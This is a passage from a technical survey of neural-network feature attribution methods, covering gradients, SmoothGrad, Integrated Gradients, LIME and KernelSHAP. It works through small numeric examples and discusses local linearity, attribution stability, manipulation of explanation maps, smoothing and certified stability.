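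Even the ordinary Swin network's loss is nearly linear in random directions, out to 4/255 per colour value. The chord deviation on a typical image (the square root of the geometric mean) is about 0.005, compared with a loss of 6.9 for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

In the worst direction, the gradient can change much sooner. Under the C‖d‖ rule, the CIFAR-100 network's curvature of 271 means the gradient can change by 10% after a step of about 0.0004, and by as much as its own size after about 0.004. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.004 is roughly equivalent to changing a single colour value by one grey level.

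For the two robust Swin networks, the corresponding distances are about 0.05 and 0.5. That is a large improvement, but both are still far shorter than 6.1, the length of a step that changes every colour value in these images by 4/255. Pixel scaling could shift the estimates by a factor of about four, which would still leave both below 6.1. Measurements along an attack agree with this estimate. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved gradually from each image towards an altered version within the 4/255 limit, the gradient grew considerably in both robust networks. The two networks had similar curvature at the original image, but a short way along the path it was much higher in the one with the gradient penalty.

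The loss of an adversarially trained network can therefore be close to linear over a region where its gradient still changes a great deal. Qin and colleagues' figure of 0.1 at 8/255 supports the near-linearity of the loss, and the Swin measurements support the change in gradient, although the two results come from different networks and datasets. For ordinary networks, the evidence supports a nearly constant gradient in every direction only within a few ten-thousandths of the input.

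## Attribution methods as linear fits over different neighbourhoods

Whether a network is nearly linear depends on the region, and attribution methods use very different regions. Seven common methods can be described as fitting a linear function to the network. They differ in where they fit it and in what the fit is meant to match.

### Slope-type methods

The plain gradient scores feature i by the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input. Many published maps show its absolute value, which hides whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

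SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise ε, which has standard deviation σ:

SmoothGrad(x) = average of ∇f(x + ε).

Sarpong and Commey point out that this average is the exact gradient of a blurred copy of the network, whose output at x is the average of f(x + ε). (This is no longer true if the software averages absolute values.) σ therefore determines how wide a region counts as local.

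### Contribution-type methods

Gradient times input scores feature i by xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. This in effect treats the slope at the input as constant all the way back to zero.

Integrated Gradients replaces that single slope with an average. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). With x′ as the baseline,

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x.

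Software usually approximates the average with 20 to 300 points. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This holds because, by the chain rule, the slopes times the differences xᵢ − x′ᵢ sum to the output's rate of change at each point on the line, and averaging that rate over the line gives the total change.

Occlusion's score for feature i is f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = x′ᵢ). It needs no gradients, only one extra forward pass per feature.

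LIME switches many features at once. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the image version step by step:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar colour, called superpixels.
2. Make 1,000 altered copies. In each one, flip a coin for every patch to decide whether to keep it or replace it with its average colour.
3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which patches are present, with more weight on copies that keep more patches. The coefficients are the scores.

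LIME's coin flips replace about half of the patches in a typical copy, even though the "L" stands for "local". Under the default settings, such a copy still gets a weight of about 0.5, compared with 1 for the intact image, so the regression is fitted mostly to images that have lost about half of their detail.

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. Start with every feature at its baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the output changes when feature i switches. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2^D combinations of D features, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP instead runs a regression like LIME's, in which a combination with k features switched on has the weight

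(D − 1) / (C(D, k) · k · (D − k)),

where C(D, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of D. The weight is infinite when all the features are on or all are off, so the fit has to match those two outputs exactly. A regression over every combination returns the exact Shapley values, and in practice KernelSHAP samples some of them.

### The local function approximation framework

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe all seven methods, plus a LIME variant called C-LIME, with one recipe. Choose a neighbourhood, meaning a random way of altering the input. Choose a loss that measures the mismatch between the network f and a linear function g. Then find

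g* = the linear g with the smallest average loss over the neighbourhood,

and use its weights as the attribution.

For SmoothGrad, the neighbourhood is the input plus Gaussian noise, and the loss is the squared distance between the network's gradient and the weights of g, ‖∇f(x + ε) − w‖². The vector with the smallest average squared distance to a set of vectors is their mean, so the best w is the average gradient, which is what SmoothGrad computes. As the noise level σ shrinks to zero, this average becomes the plain gradient. C-LIME uses the same noise but fits g to the network's outputs. By Stein's lemma, a property of Gaussian noise, its best weights are the same average gradient.

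The contribution-type methods can be described by multiplying each feature xᵢ by a factor between 0 and 1, where 0 gives the baseline (here zero) and 1 gives the feature's actual value. Changing the factor for feature i changes the output at a rate of xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrated Gradients raises all the factors together from 0 to 1 and fits the average of these rates. Gradient times input does the same with the factors very close to 1. LIME and KernelSHAP set each factor to either 0 or 1 and fit the outputs, while occlusion sets one factor at a time to 0 and fits the resulting drop in output.

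A slope-type score is a rate per unit of the feature, and a contribution-type score is a rate per full move of the feature from its baseline to its actual value. Han and colleagues note that if the linear model g took the features themselves as inputs, Integrated Gradients would return the average gradient along the line from the baseline to the input, without multiplying by the input.

The framework does not show that any of these fits is good. A mean always minimises squared distance, so any method that averages gradients counts as a linear fit. Occlusion fits one coefficient to each measured drop, so its fit has zero error for any network. The framework also excludes methods such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which change the rules of the backward pass and can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function.

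Linear fits also appear outside feature attribution. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Datamodels, a method that predicts a network's output based on which examples it was trained on.

### Seven attributions for one prediction

The example network f(x1, x2) = x1 + 3·max(0, x2 − 0.5) has an output of 0.8 at B = (0.5, 0.6). With a baseline of (0, 0), the seven methods give these scores:

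| Method | Where it evaluates the network | What it fits | Attribution at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | At B | Slopes | (1, 3) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | Random points around B | Slopes | (1, 2.5) |
| Gradient times input | At B | Dial rates | (0.5, 1.8) |
| Integrated Gradients | Along the line from zero to B | Dial rates | (0.5, 0.3) |
| Occlusion | B, and B with one feature at zero | Drops in output | (0.5, 0.3) |
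| LIME | Random on-off combinations | Outputs | (0.5, 0.3) |
| KernelSHAP | On-off combinations, weighted differently | Outputs | (0.5, 0.3) |

The gradient, SmoothGrad and gradient times input rank x2 first, and the other four methods rank x1 first.

SmoothGrad's second score is below 3 because the noise pushes x2 under the threshold of 0.5 in about 16% of draws, and the slope there is zero. For occlusion, setting x1 to zero lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.3, and setting x2 to zero lowers it to 0.5. The four on-off combinations of the inputs have outputs of 0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. A linear function with coefficients 0.5 and 0.3 fits these exactly, so LIME and KernelSHAP give the same scores even though they weight the combinations differently, ignoring a small penalty that LIME puts on large coefficients.

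The scores from gradient times input add up to 2.3, but the output is only 0.8. The method applies the slope of 3 to the whole distance from x2 = 0 to x2 = 0.6, although x2 affects the output only between 0.5 and 0.6.

The methods disagree even though the network is exactly linear within 0.1 of B. Local linearity near the input is not enough for contribution-type methods to agree, because most of them also depend on the network's behaviour near the baseline.

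Methods that only switch features on and off can also miss nonlinearity completely. Here they fit all four combinations perfectly, although x2 has no effect over most of the range from 0 to 0.6. Han and colleagues make a similar point with sine functions. For example, sin(πx) is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so an on-off method with a baseline of zero gives x a score of zero at x = 1, even though the slope there is −π.

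### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also prove that no linear explanation of a nonlinear network is accurate in every neighbourhood. Let d be the smallest maximum error that any linear function can achieve over all possible inputs. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its maximum error is at least d.

The proof takes the input where the explanation's error is largest and uses the line from x to that input as the new neighbourhood. The error at that input is at least d, because every linear function has a maximum error of at least d.

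In the example network, suppose both features run from 0 to 1 and the loss is the absolute error. The best overall linear function is x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.375, which is never off by more than 0.375. The linear function that matches the network around B is x1 + 3·x2 − 1.5. It is exact whenever x2 is at least 0.5, but off by 1.5 when x2 is 0.

The theorem does not limit how far away the bad neighbourhood is, so an explanation can still be accurate over every region a user cares about. For an exactly linear network, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out.

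### Three experiments

Han and colleagues tested the framework on two datasets, one with 20 features for predicting a country's life expectancy and one with 24 features for predicting whether a borrower will fall behind on a home-equity credit line. On each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, and they explained 100 test predictions per model.

The first experiment compared standard software for the seven methods with versions built from the framework. Each method was closest to its counterpart. On a life-expectancy network with three hidden layers, the attributions also formed two clusters, one containing the gradient and SmoothGrad and the other containing the five contribution-type methods. An exactly linear model would produce the same clusters, and this network may have been close to linear, since its test error was only 16% below that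 of the linear regression.

They then explained the linear regression itself. The gradient and SmoothGrad recovered its weights, and the other five methods recovered the weights multiplied by the input.

The last experiment tested whether the features that a method ranked lowest had little effect. The output changed least for the contribution-type methods when the researchers set those features to zero, and least for the slope-type methods when they added random noise instead. Which kind of method does best on a benchmark can therefore depend on how the benchmark alters the input.

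### Opposite rankings on a linear model

On a linear function f(x) = w·x + b, slope-type methods return w, and contribution-type methods with a shared baseline x′ return wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

Slopes and contributions can rank features in opposite orders. For the earlier function f(x1, x2) = 3x1 + x2 at the input (0.1, 2), with a zero baseline, the slopes are (3, 1) and the contributions are (0.3, 2).

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* gives an example in which investing x1 and x2 dollars in two funds produces a total capital of 1.05·x1 + 10·x2 after ten years. Someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The second has the larger slope, so an extra dollar would earn far more there. But the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. Ranking the investments by slope is correct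 for deciding where to put more money, and ranking them by contribution is correct for explaining where the total came from.

Slopes also depend on the units of the inputs. Suppose we record x1 in units a tenth of the size, so that 0.1 becomes 1 and the weight of 3 becomes 0.3. The slopes change from (3, 1) to (0.3, 1), so x2 now ranks first, while the contributions are still (0.3, 2). This matters more for a table that mixes incomes with ages than for pixels, which share a scale.

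Researchers disagree about whether slope-type or contribution-type methods are better. Han and colleagues recommend slope-type methods for continuous features because they think an explanation of a linear model should recover the model. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, consider plain gradients unsuitable for showing what each feature adds to a prediction. These arguments assume different purposes, so neither settles the question. Contribution-type scores can also be used to recover a linear model's weights, by dividing each score by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, unless that difference is zero.

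### The effect of a non-zero baseline

Changing the baseline doesn't affect slope-type scores, but it can change the size and sign of contribution-type scores. In the linear example, replacing the zero baseline with (0.3, 1.9), which might be the average input, changes the contributions at (0.1, 2) from (0.3, 2) to (−0.6, 0.1). x1 then ranks first by magnitude, and its score is negative because the input's x1 is below the baseline's.

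Gradient times input always uses a baseline of zero, so it disagrees with Integrated Gradients on this linear function if Integrated Gradients uses the average input as its baseline.

LIME's replacement colour works as a baseline too. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, on a linear model and with many samples, the score of a patch approaches

the sum over its pixels of weight × (pixel value − replacement value).

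The default replacement value is the patch's average. If the model gives every pixel in a patch the same weight, the differences between the pixels and their average cancel and the patch scores zero, even if its brightness has a large effect on the output.

The same formula links LIME to Integrated Gradients. Garreau and Mardaoui computed Integrated Gradients with LIME's replacement image as the baseline, summed the scores within each patch, and compared the two methods' top five patches. They measured overlap as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

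| Network | Images | Layers | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 |
| Larger convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 0.43 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 0.35 |

Random choices would overlap by about 0.05. Since the two methods used the same patches and baseline, nonlinearity between the baseline and the image is a likely reason for the lower overlap in the larger networks. LIME's random sampling may also contribute. Garreau and Mardaoui did not measure how linear the networks were, and the one-hidden-layer network was only 35% accurate.

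### Agreement without linearity

Some methods agree because their formulas reduce to the same calculation, even on networks that are far from linear. Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP with its standard rule and DeepLIFT both amount to ordinary backpropagation with one change. Each unit's derivative gives way to a ratio. With h as the unit's activation function, LRP uses h(z)/z, and DeepLIFT uses

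(h(z) − h(z′)) / (z − z′),

where z′ is the unit's value at the baseline.

For a ReLU, h(z)/z is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, the same as the derivative. LRP therefore equals gradient times input on every ReLU network, and both give (0.5, 1.8) at B. DeepLIFT gives (0.5, 0.3). Between the baseline and B, the hidden unit's z rises from −0.5 to 0.1 and its output rises from 0 to 0.1, so the ratio of output change to input change is 1/6 and the score for x2 is 3 × 1/6 × 0.6 = 0.3.

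The difference comes from the constant −0.5 inside the unit. In a ReLU network without such constants, scaling the input down scales every z by the same factor, so no unit switches on or off between zero and the input. The gradient is therefore the same along that line, and gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT all give the same attributions when the baseline is zero.

For example, all four methods give (2, −1) for max(0, x1 − x2) at the input (2, 1), although the function is not linear. Their agreement shows only that the function is linear along the line from zero to the input. Occlusion gives (1, −1), because setting x1 to zero turns the unit off.

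Ancona and colleagues also test whether the drop in the output when any group of features is set to zero equals the sum of those features' scores. The four methods and occlusion pass this test for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly. A very shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative came close to behaving linearly. Each word contributed almost independently of the others, and the five methods were practically equivalent.

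### Comparing methods with matching settings

Koenen and Wright sort attribution methods by what they measure. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity. Gradient times input and LRP measure effects relative to a fixed baseline, usually zero. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT let the user choose the baseline, and Shapley-based methods average over many baselines drawn from the data.

They tested these groups on artificial data in which the outcome was a sum of known effects, one per feature, plus noise. They correlated each feature's scores with its true effects across 1,000 test inputs. With the features centred on zero, most contribution-type methods followed the true effects closely, although gradient times input did worse on nonlinear effects. The slope-type methods unsurprisingly failed, since the slope of a linear effect is the same for every input and cannot track how much the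 feature contributes to each one. On another task, where only 10 of the 20 features mattered, the gradient identified the relevant ones almost perfectly when the effects were linear.

Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. Their evidence supports this for simple additive data, but they did not test data with interactions or correlated features, which could also make methods disagree. Correlation across inputs is unaffected by constant shifts. On a linear model, moving the baseline shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount, so the correlation stays perfect even though the ranking of features for a single input can change.

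In their 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods have matching settings. These include the baseline, the path from baseline to input, the way of altering inputs, and the definition of an absent feature. Before reporting a disagreement, they advise researchers to:

- check that both methods explain the same output, such as a logit, and use the same features;
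- compare the baselines and the definitions of an absent feature;
- measure how much of the difference comes from sampling or other approximation errors.

This rule makes sense for comparing a gradient with a SHAP score, because the two can rank features in opposite orders even on a perfectly linear model. Taken literally, though, it excludes some useful comparisons. Integrated Gradients and occlusion alter the input in different ways, so their settings do not match, but they must agree on any linear function if they share a baseline. They give different scores for max(0, x1 − x2), so this function cannot be linear over the range between the baseline and the input.

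## Testing whether attributions are stable for similar inputs

A stability test changes an input slightly, recomputes the attribution and measures how far it has moved. For the plain gradient, the network's curvature limits how far it can move. Other methods have different limits, and some also vary at random.

### How far an attribution can move

If β is again the fastest rate at which the gradient changes, a step d changes the gradient by at most β‖d‖:

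‖∇f(x + d) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ β‖d‖.

The plain gradient method uses the gradient as the attribution, so the limit on how much the gradient can change also applies to the attribution. This limit is zero for a linear function.

Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by each feature's distance from its baseline, and a step changes both factors. Moving the input by d moves a point a fraction t of the way along the path by only td, so the gradient there changes by at most βt‖d‖. Averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives β‖d‖/2. With the change in the multiplier added, the limit is

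‖IG(x + d) − IG(x)‖ ≤ (Mβ/2 + G)‖d‖,

where M is the largest distance between a feature and its baseline value, and G is the steepest slope of any feature along the paths. Myana and colleagues derived a limit with the same factor of one half for a variant of Integrated Gradients. The curvature term is halved, but β now has to hold all the way to the baseline. The G term also remains when the function is linear, because contributions change with the features themselves.

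ReLU networks have no finite β, yet Integrated Gradients scores often don't jump at an edge. In the example network f(x1, x2) = x1 + 3·max(0, x2 − 0.5), the Integrated Gradients score for x2 is 3(x2 − 0.5) just above the threshold, so it rises continuously from zero. The scores can jump if the edge passes through the baseline, because the whole path from the baseline switches sides when the input crosses the edge. For max(0, x1 − x2) with a zero baseline, the scores are (2, −1.999) at the input (2, 1.999) and (0, 0) at (2, 2.001), although the outputs differ by only 0.001.

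The change in exact Shapley values between similar inputs can be bounded without using curvature. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) starts from L, the fastest rate at which the output changes. A Shapley value averages differences between two outputs, one with the feature on and one with it off. A step d changes each output by at most L‖d‖, so it changes each difference by at most 2L‖d‖. With D features, the whole attribution changes by at most 2√D·L‖d‖. For a 784-pixel image this bound is 56L‖d‖, which is probably far more than the typical change.

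### Sampling noise in LIME and SHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP attributions also vary randomly between runs, because both methods draw new samples each time. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) therefore describes LIME as unstable by design.

Linearity helps here as well. If the output were exactly linear in the on-off switches, a plain regression would find the same coefficients from almost any large enough set of copies. Nonlinearity leaves errors that differ from draw to draw, and the coefficients then differ too. (Methods that draw random baselines can vary even on a linear model.)

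This noise can dominate a test that divides by the size of the step. If two runs on the same input typically differ by 0.05, a step of 0.001 gives a ratio of about 50, regardless of the model. Reusing the same random draws for both inputs removes much of the effect.

### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure the largest ratio of attribution change to input change within a distance ε of x. With φ for the attribution and y for a nearby input, this is

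max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖.

For the plain gradient of a smooth function, the ratio cannot exceed β. The researchers searched for the worst y with ε = 0.1, using up to 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. For categorical data, where a tiny change means little, they compared each input only with its neighbours in the test set.

On a convolutional MNIST classifier, slight changes to the image affected the attributions from every method they tested, LIME's most of all. When they slightly altered a photograph of a dog, a classifier's probability for the breed fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map changed markedly. They also tested LIME and SHAP on random forests. A random forest's output changes in steps, so some of the variation in those attributions may come from the model.

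### Maximum sensitivity

The Lipschitz ratio can grow without limit for the gradient of a ReLU network. In the example network, moving x2 from 0.499 to 0.501 changes the gradient by 3 over a distance of 0.002, a ratio of 1,500. Moving the two points ten times closer together raises the ratio to 15,000.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, therefore leave out the division and report the largest change within a radius r:

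maximum sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

This is finite whenever the scores are, and random sampling gives a usable estimate. The result depends heavily on the radius r. For the gradient at A = (0.5, 0.45), it is 0 when r = 0.04 and 3 when r = 0.06, because the edge is 0.05 from A.

### Relative stability

A method with larger scores has larger changes, so neither measure is fair across methods. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use percentage changes instead. They divide each feature's change in score by its original score, take the length of the resulting vector, and divide that by one of three quantities:

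- the percentage change in the input;
- the percentage change in the network's internal values;
- the change in the logits.

The last two versions allow an attribution to change if the network's behaviour has changed. Agarwal and colleagues show why this could matter with a small network trained on two rings of points. Some altered inputs kept their predicted class, but the network's internal values for them resembled those for the other class.

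They tested six attribution methods and a random control on three datasets of personal data, covering credit risk, bail and income. For each dataset they took 100 test inputs and made 50 altered copies of each. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the versions of the measure that use the network's behaviour, by 12.7% on average. A weakness of the measure is that it divides by each feature's score separately, so a feature with a score near zero can dominate the result. At A, the gradient's score for x2 is exactly zero, so the percentage change is undefined.

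Dividing by the length of the whole attribution avoids this problem. Myana and colleagues did this in 2026 for six ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images with 50 random changes each. The maximum sensitivity of Integrated Gradients was between 0.35 and 0.90, and SmoothGrad's was 5 to 17 times lower. When they divided by length, SmoothGrad's advantage mostly disappeared, and on two of the six networks SmoothGrad was less stable than Integrated Gradients. Much of the difference in maximum sensitivity may reflect the size of the scores, because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input and SmoothGrad does not.

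### Cosine similarity between nearest neighbours

In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) paired each image with its nearest neighbour in the test set, instead of with an altered image, and computed the cosine between the two attributions. They used the weights of the linear region containing an image as its attribution, so two images in the same region had a cosine of exactly 1.

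This happened for about half of the 600 images they sampled from each of two clothing datasets, and LIME scored lower throughout. But their networks had only ten hidden units, and the training images fell into 78 regions in one network and 23 in the other. In the much larger MNIST network that Lee and colleagues measured, every test image was in a different region, so no pair would have matched.

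*Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test with 1,000 images per dataset and a network of 484 hidden units. Integrated Gradients gave neighbouring images more similar attributions than the gradient or gradient times input did, and region weights gave the most similar attributions. The comparison may favour region weights, because the gradient methods apparently explained probabilities, whose gradients can change within a linear region.

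Cong and colleagues also found that no single step size suits every input, because an input can lie arbitrarily close to the edge of its region. With steps of 0.0001, the altered copies crossed into another region for about 1% of MNIST images. Their method therefore starts with a wide neighbourhood and halves it until one linear function fits all the samples.

The example network shows how much the choice of measure matters. These are the results for the move from A to B = (0.5, 0.6), a distance of 0.15:

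| Method | Change | Change divided by distance | Change relative to size at A | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 20 | 300% | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input | 1.8 | 12 | 360% | 0.27 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3 | 2 | 60% | 0.86 |

The gradient is the least stable method by absolute change, and gradient times input is the least stable by relative change and by cosine.

### Attributions that change when the prediction does not

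In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and searched for barely visible changes that would alter the attribution as much as possible while keeping the predicted class. They found such changes for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, and got the same result on CIFAR-10. They measured how much the attribution changed by comparing the rankings of all the pixels and counting how many of the top pixels stayed at the top. They worry that a doctor, for example, might use an attribution map to choose where to take a biopsy, when the map for an almost identical scan would have highlighted a different place.

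In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that a barely visible change to an image could make its attribution map look like the map of an unrelated image. This worked for six attribution methods on a standard image classifier, with 100 images per method. The predicted class stayed the same every time, and the outputs typically changed by only about 0.001.

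Their explanation starts from the set of inputs that share the same output, which forms a surface in the input space. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. If the gradient's direction changes as the input moves along the surface, the surface must bend. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

‖n(y) − n(x)‖ ≤ λ·ℓ,

where n is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the surface's greatest curvature nearby, and ℓ is the length of the shortest path from x to y along the surface. That path can be much longer than the straight line between the two inputs, so inputs that look alike can have very different gradients.

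A ReLU network's surface has sharp corners, and no finite λ holds across them. In the example network, the inputs (0.5, 0.499) and (0.497, 0.501) both give an output of exactly 0.5, but the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (1, 3) because the surface has a corner between them.

Dai and colleagues argue that when similar inputs receive different explanations, the explanations cannot all be correct. These two gradients are a counterexample, since both are correct. The argument is stronger if an attribution is supposed to describe the whole neighbourhood, because neither gradient does that.

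The worst case is also a poor guide to how attributions change under ordinary variation such as camera noise, because random noise rarely moves an input in the directions that a search finds. Testing for that variation requires random changes. However, a test with 50 random changes per image can miss severe instability, so a search is needed when the concern is manipulation.

### Why stability needs a measure of faithfulness

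A method that gives every input the same scores passes every one of these tests. It has a maximum sensitivity of zero and a cosine of 1, and it explains nothing. Yeh and colleagues make this point about their own measure, and pair it with a measure of faithfulness called infidelity. For a change I that takes the input from x to x − I, infidelity is

average of (I·φ(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])².

The first term is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and the second is the true change. On a linear function, the gradient has an infidelity of zero for any choice of input changes.

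On other functions, a faithfulness score depends on the size of the input changes tested. At B, for example, the gradient is (1, 3) and a constant attribution gives (1, 1). If x2 falls by 0.05, the output falls by 0.15. The gradient predicts this exactly, while the constant attribution predicts 0.05. If x2 falls to zero, the output falls by 0.3. The gradient predicts 1.8 and the constant attribution predicts 0.6, so the constant attribution is closer. A faithfulness score, like a stability score, therefore needs to be reported with the range of changes it covers.

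In practice, too, a more stable method is not always more accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared attributions with known feature effects for two simple classifiers, logistic regression and naive Bayes. Of the three methods tested, LIME was the least stable and the most accurate.

Another approach rewards an attribution for changing when the prediction changes. Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, divides an image into patches and hides random sets of them, 5,000 times per image, to estimate how strongly each patch affects the prediction and the attribution. The score is the rank correlation between these two effects. A constant attribution gets no credit, because no patch affects it. However, an attribution with wrong values can still score high if the same patches matter to both it and the prediction.

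*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) notes a narrower definition of stability in the literature, which allows only unimportant features to change. This avoids penalising a method for responding to a real change, but someone has to decide which features are unimportant. x2 is unimportant according to the gradient at A, but changing it by 0.15 makes it the most important feature.

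### Smoothing the attribution

SmoothGrad's averaging turns a jump in the gradient into a gradual change. With a noise level of σ = 0.1, x2 is above the threshold in about 31% of the noisy copies of A, so the averaged slope for x2 at A is about 0.93 instead of 0. At B, it is about 2.52 instead of 3. For the two points at 0.499 and 0.501, the difference in slope shrinks from 3 to about 0.024.

The feature ranking still flips between A and B, since x1 has a slope of 1 at both. Raising σ to 0.3 gives x2 a slope of 1.30 at A and 1.89 at B, which ranks it first at both. But x2 has no effect on the output at A unless it rises by more than 0.05, and the score of 1.30 does not show this.

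*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a general limit on how fast SmoothGrad's attribution can change as the input changes. The limit is proportional to the network's largest gradient divided by σ, the standard deviation of the added noise, so doubling σ halves the limit. It does not depend on the number of features.

Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the network's units instead. They compute attributions on a copy of the network with softplus functions in place of ReLUs, while the original network still makes the predictions. For a single unit, they proved that this is equivalent to SmoothGrad with noise that is close to Gaussian. In the example network, a softplus sharpness of about 17 corresponds to σ = 0.1 and gives slopes of 0.89 and 2.55. In deeper networks, the two methods only produce similar-looking maps, but the softplus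 method needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. Both methods made attributions considerably harder to manipulate.

Smoothing might be expected to make an attribution less faithful. Yeh and colleagues found that a modest amount usually helps with both:

| Dataset | Method | Maximum sensitivity, before and after | Infidelity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradient | 0.86, 0.23 | 4.12, 1.84 |
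| CIFAR-10 | Gradient times input | 1.15, 1.15 | 15.99, 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 1.08, 0.90 | 16.03, 15.90 |
| ImageNet | Gradient times input | 1.16, 0.59 | 0.25, 0.24 |
| ImageNet | Integrated Gradients | 0.93, 0.48 | 0.24, 0.23 |

Smoothing did not change the sensitivity of gradient times input on CIFAR-10, and it reduced infidelity on ImageNet only by a tiny amount. Smoothing can reduce infidelity because Yeh and colleagues measured it over large changes to the input, such as removing a square of the image, and an average slope can predict the effects of such changes better than the slope at one point. For very small changes, the plain gradient gives the best possible linear prediction, so smoothing can only make the prediction worse.

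Too much smoothing makes an attribution nearly as uninformative as a constant one. Myana and colleagues designed a variant of Integrated Gradients that divides each change in output along the path among the pixels, with a setting called the temperature that controls how evenly. At high temperatures, every pixel gets nearly the same share, so the map is very stable but no longer separates informative pixels from the rest. They therefore chose an intermediate temperature. At that setting, their method was 30 to 200 times as stable as the next best method by maximum sensitivity, but only 1.4 to 13 times as stable by the relative measure.

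Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, derived a similar trade-off for attribution maps learned by optimisation. Their upper bound on the inconsistency between neighbouring inputs is proportional to the sum of the map's scores, so shrinking the map makes it more consistent but also removes features the classifier needs. They blame the network for most unreliable attributions, which suggests changing how it is trained instead of smoothing its explanations.

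### Certified stability

Sampling can find similar inputs that change an attribution, but it cannot prove that none exist. A certificate guarantees that no change to the input within a given distance will alter the result. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) produces a certificate for each pixel by treating the attribution map as a set of labels, such as "important" and "unimportant". The method adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, computes a map each time, and gives each pixel its most common label.

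When there are two labels and one wins a share p of the votes, no change shorter than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so a share of 84% gives 1 and a share of 69% gives 0.5. In the example network with σ = 0.1, suppose the label is the feature with the steeper slope. At B, x2 wins in 84% of the noisy copies, so R is 0.1. At A, x1 wins in 69% of them, so R is 0.05.

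These radii equal the two region margins because this network has only one edge. In a larger network, a label can win the vote across many edges, so the certified radius can be much larger than the region margin. The guarantee covers the winning label, which may differ from the label in the original map. It also holds only with high probability, because software estimates p from a finite number of copies.

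*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) also certifies stability, but defines it as whether a prediction made from only the features an attribution selects stays the same when other features are added back. Earlier certificates relied on heavily smoothed classifiers, which reduced accuracy, and the guarantees were often too cautious to be useful. Jin and colleagues instead estimate how often the prediction stays the same. Their method works with any attribution, and they found that mild smoothing gave a better balance between accuracy and stability.

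## Training networks to be more locally linear

A network can be trained so that its gradient changes less around each input, which makes even the plain gradient stable. Smoothing an attribution, by contrast, leaves the network unchanged. The training methods differ widely in how much computation they need, and they have worked much better on small images than on large ones.

### Enlarging the linear regions

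Lee and colleagues added the region margin to the training objective of a ReLU network. Their first version minimises

loss − λ · (region margin),

where λ sets how much a larger margin is worth. This is hard to optimise. The margin depends only on the hidden unit with the smallest |z|/‖∇z‖, so each input provides a training signal for one unit, and the ratio can grow without limit as ‖∇z‖ approaches zero.

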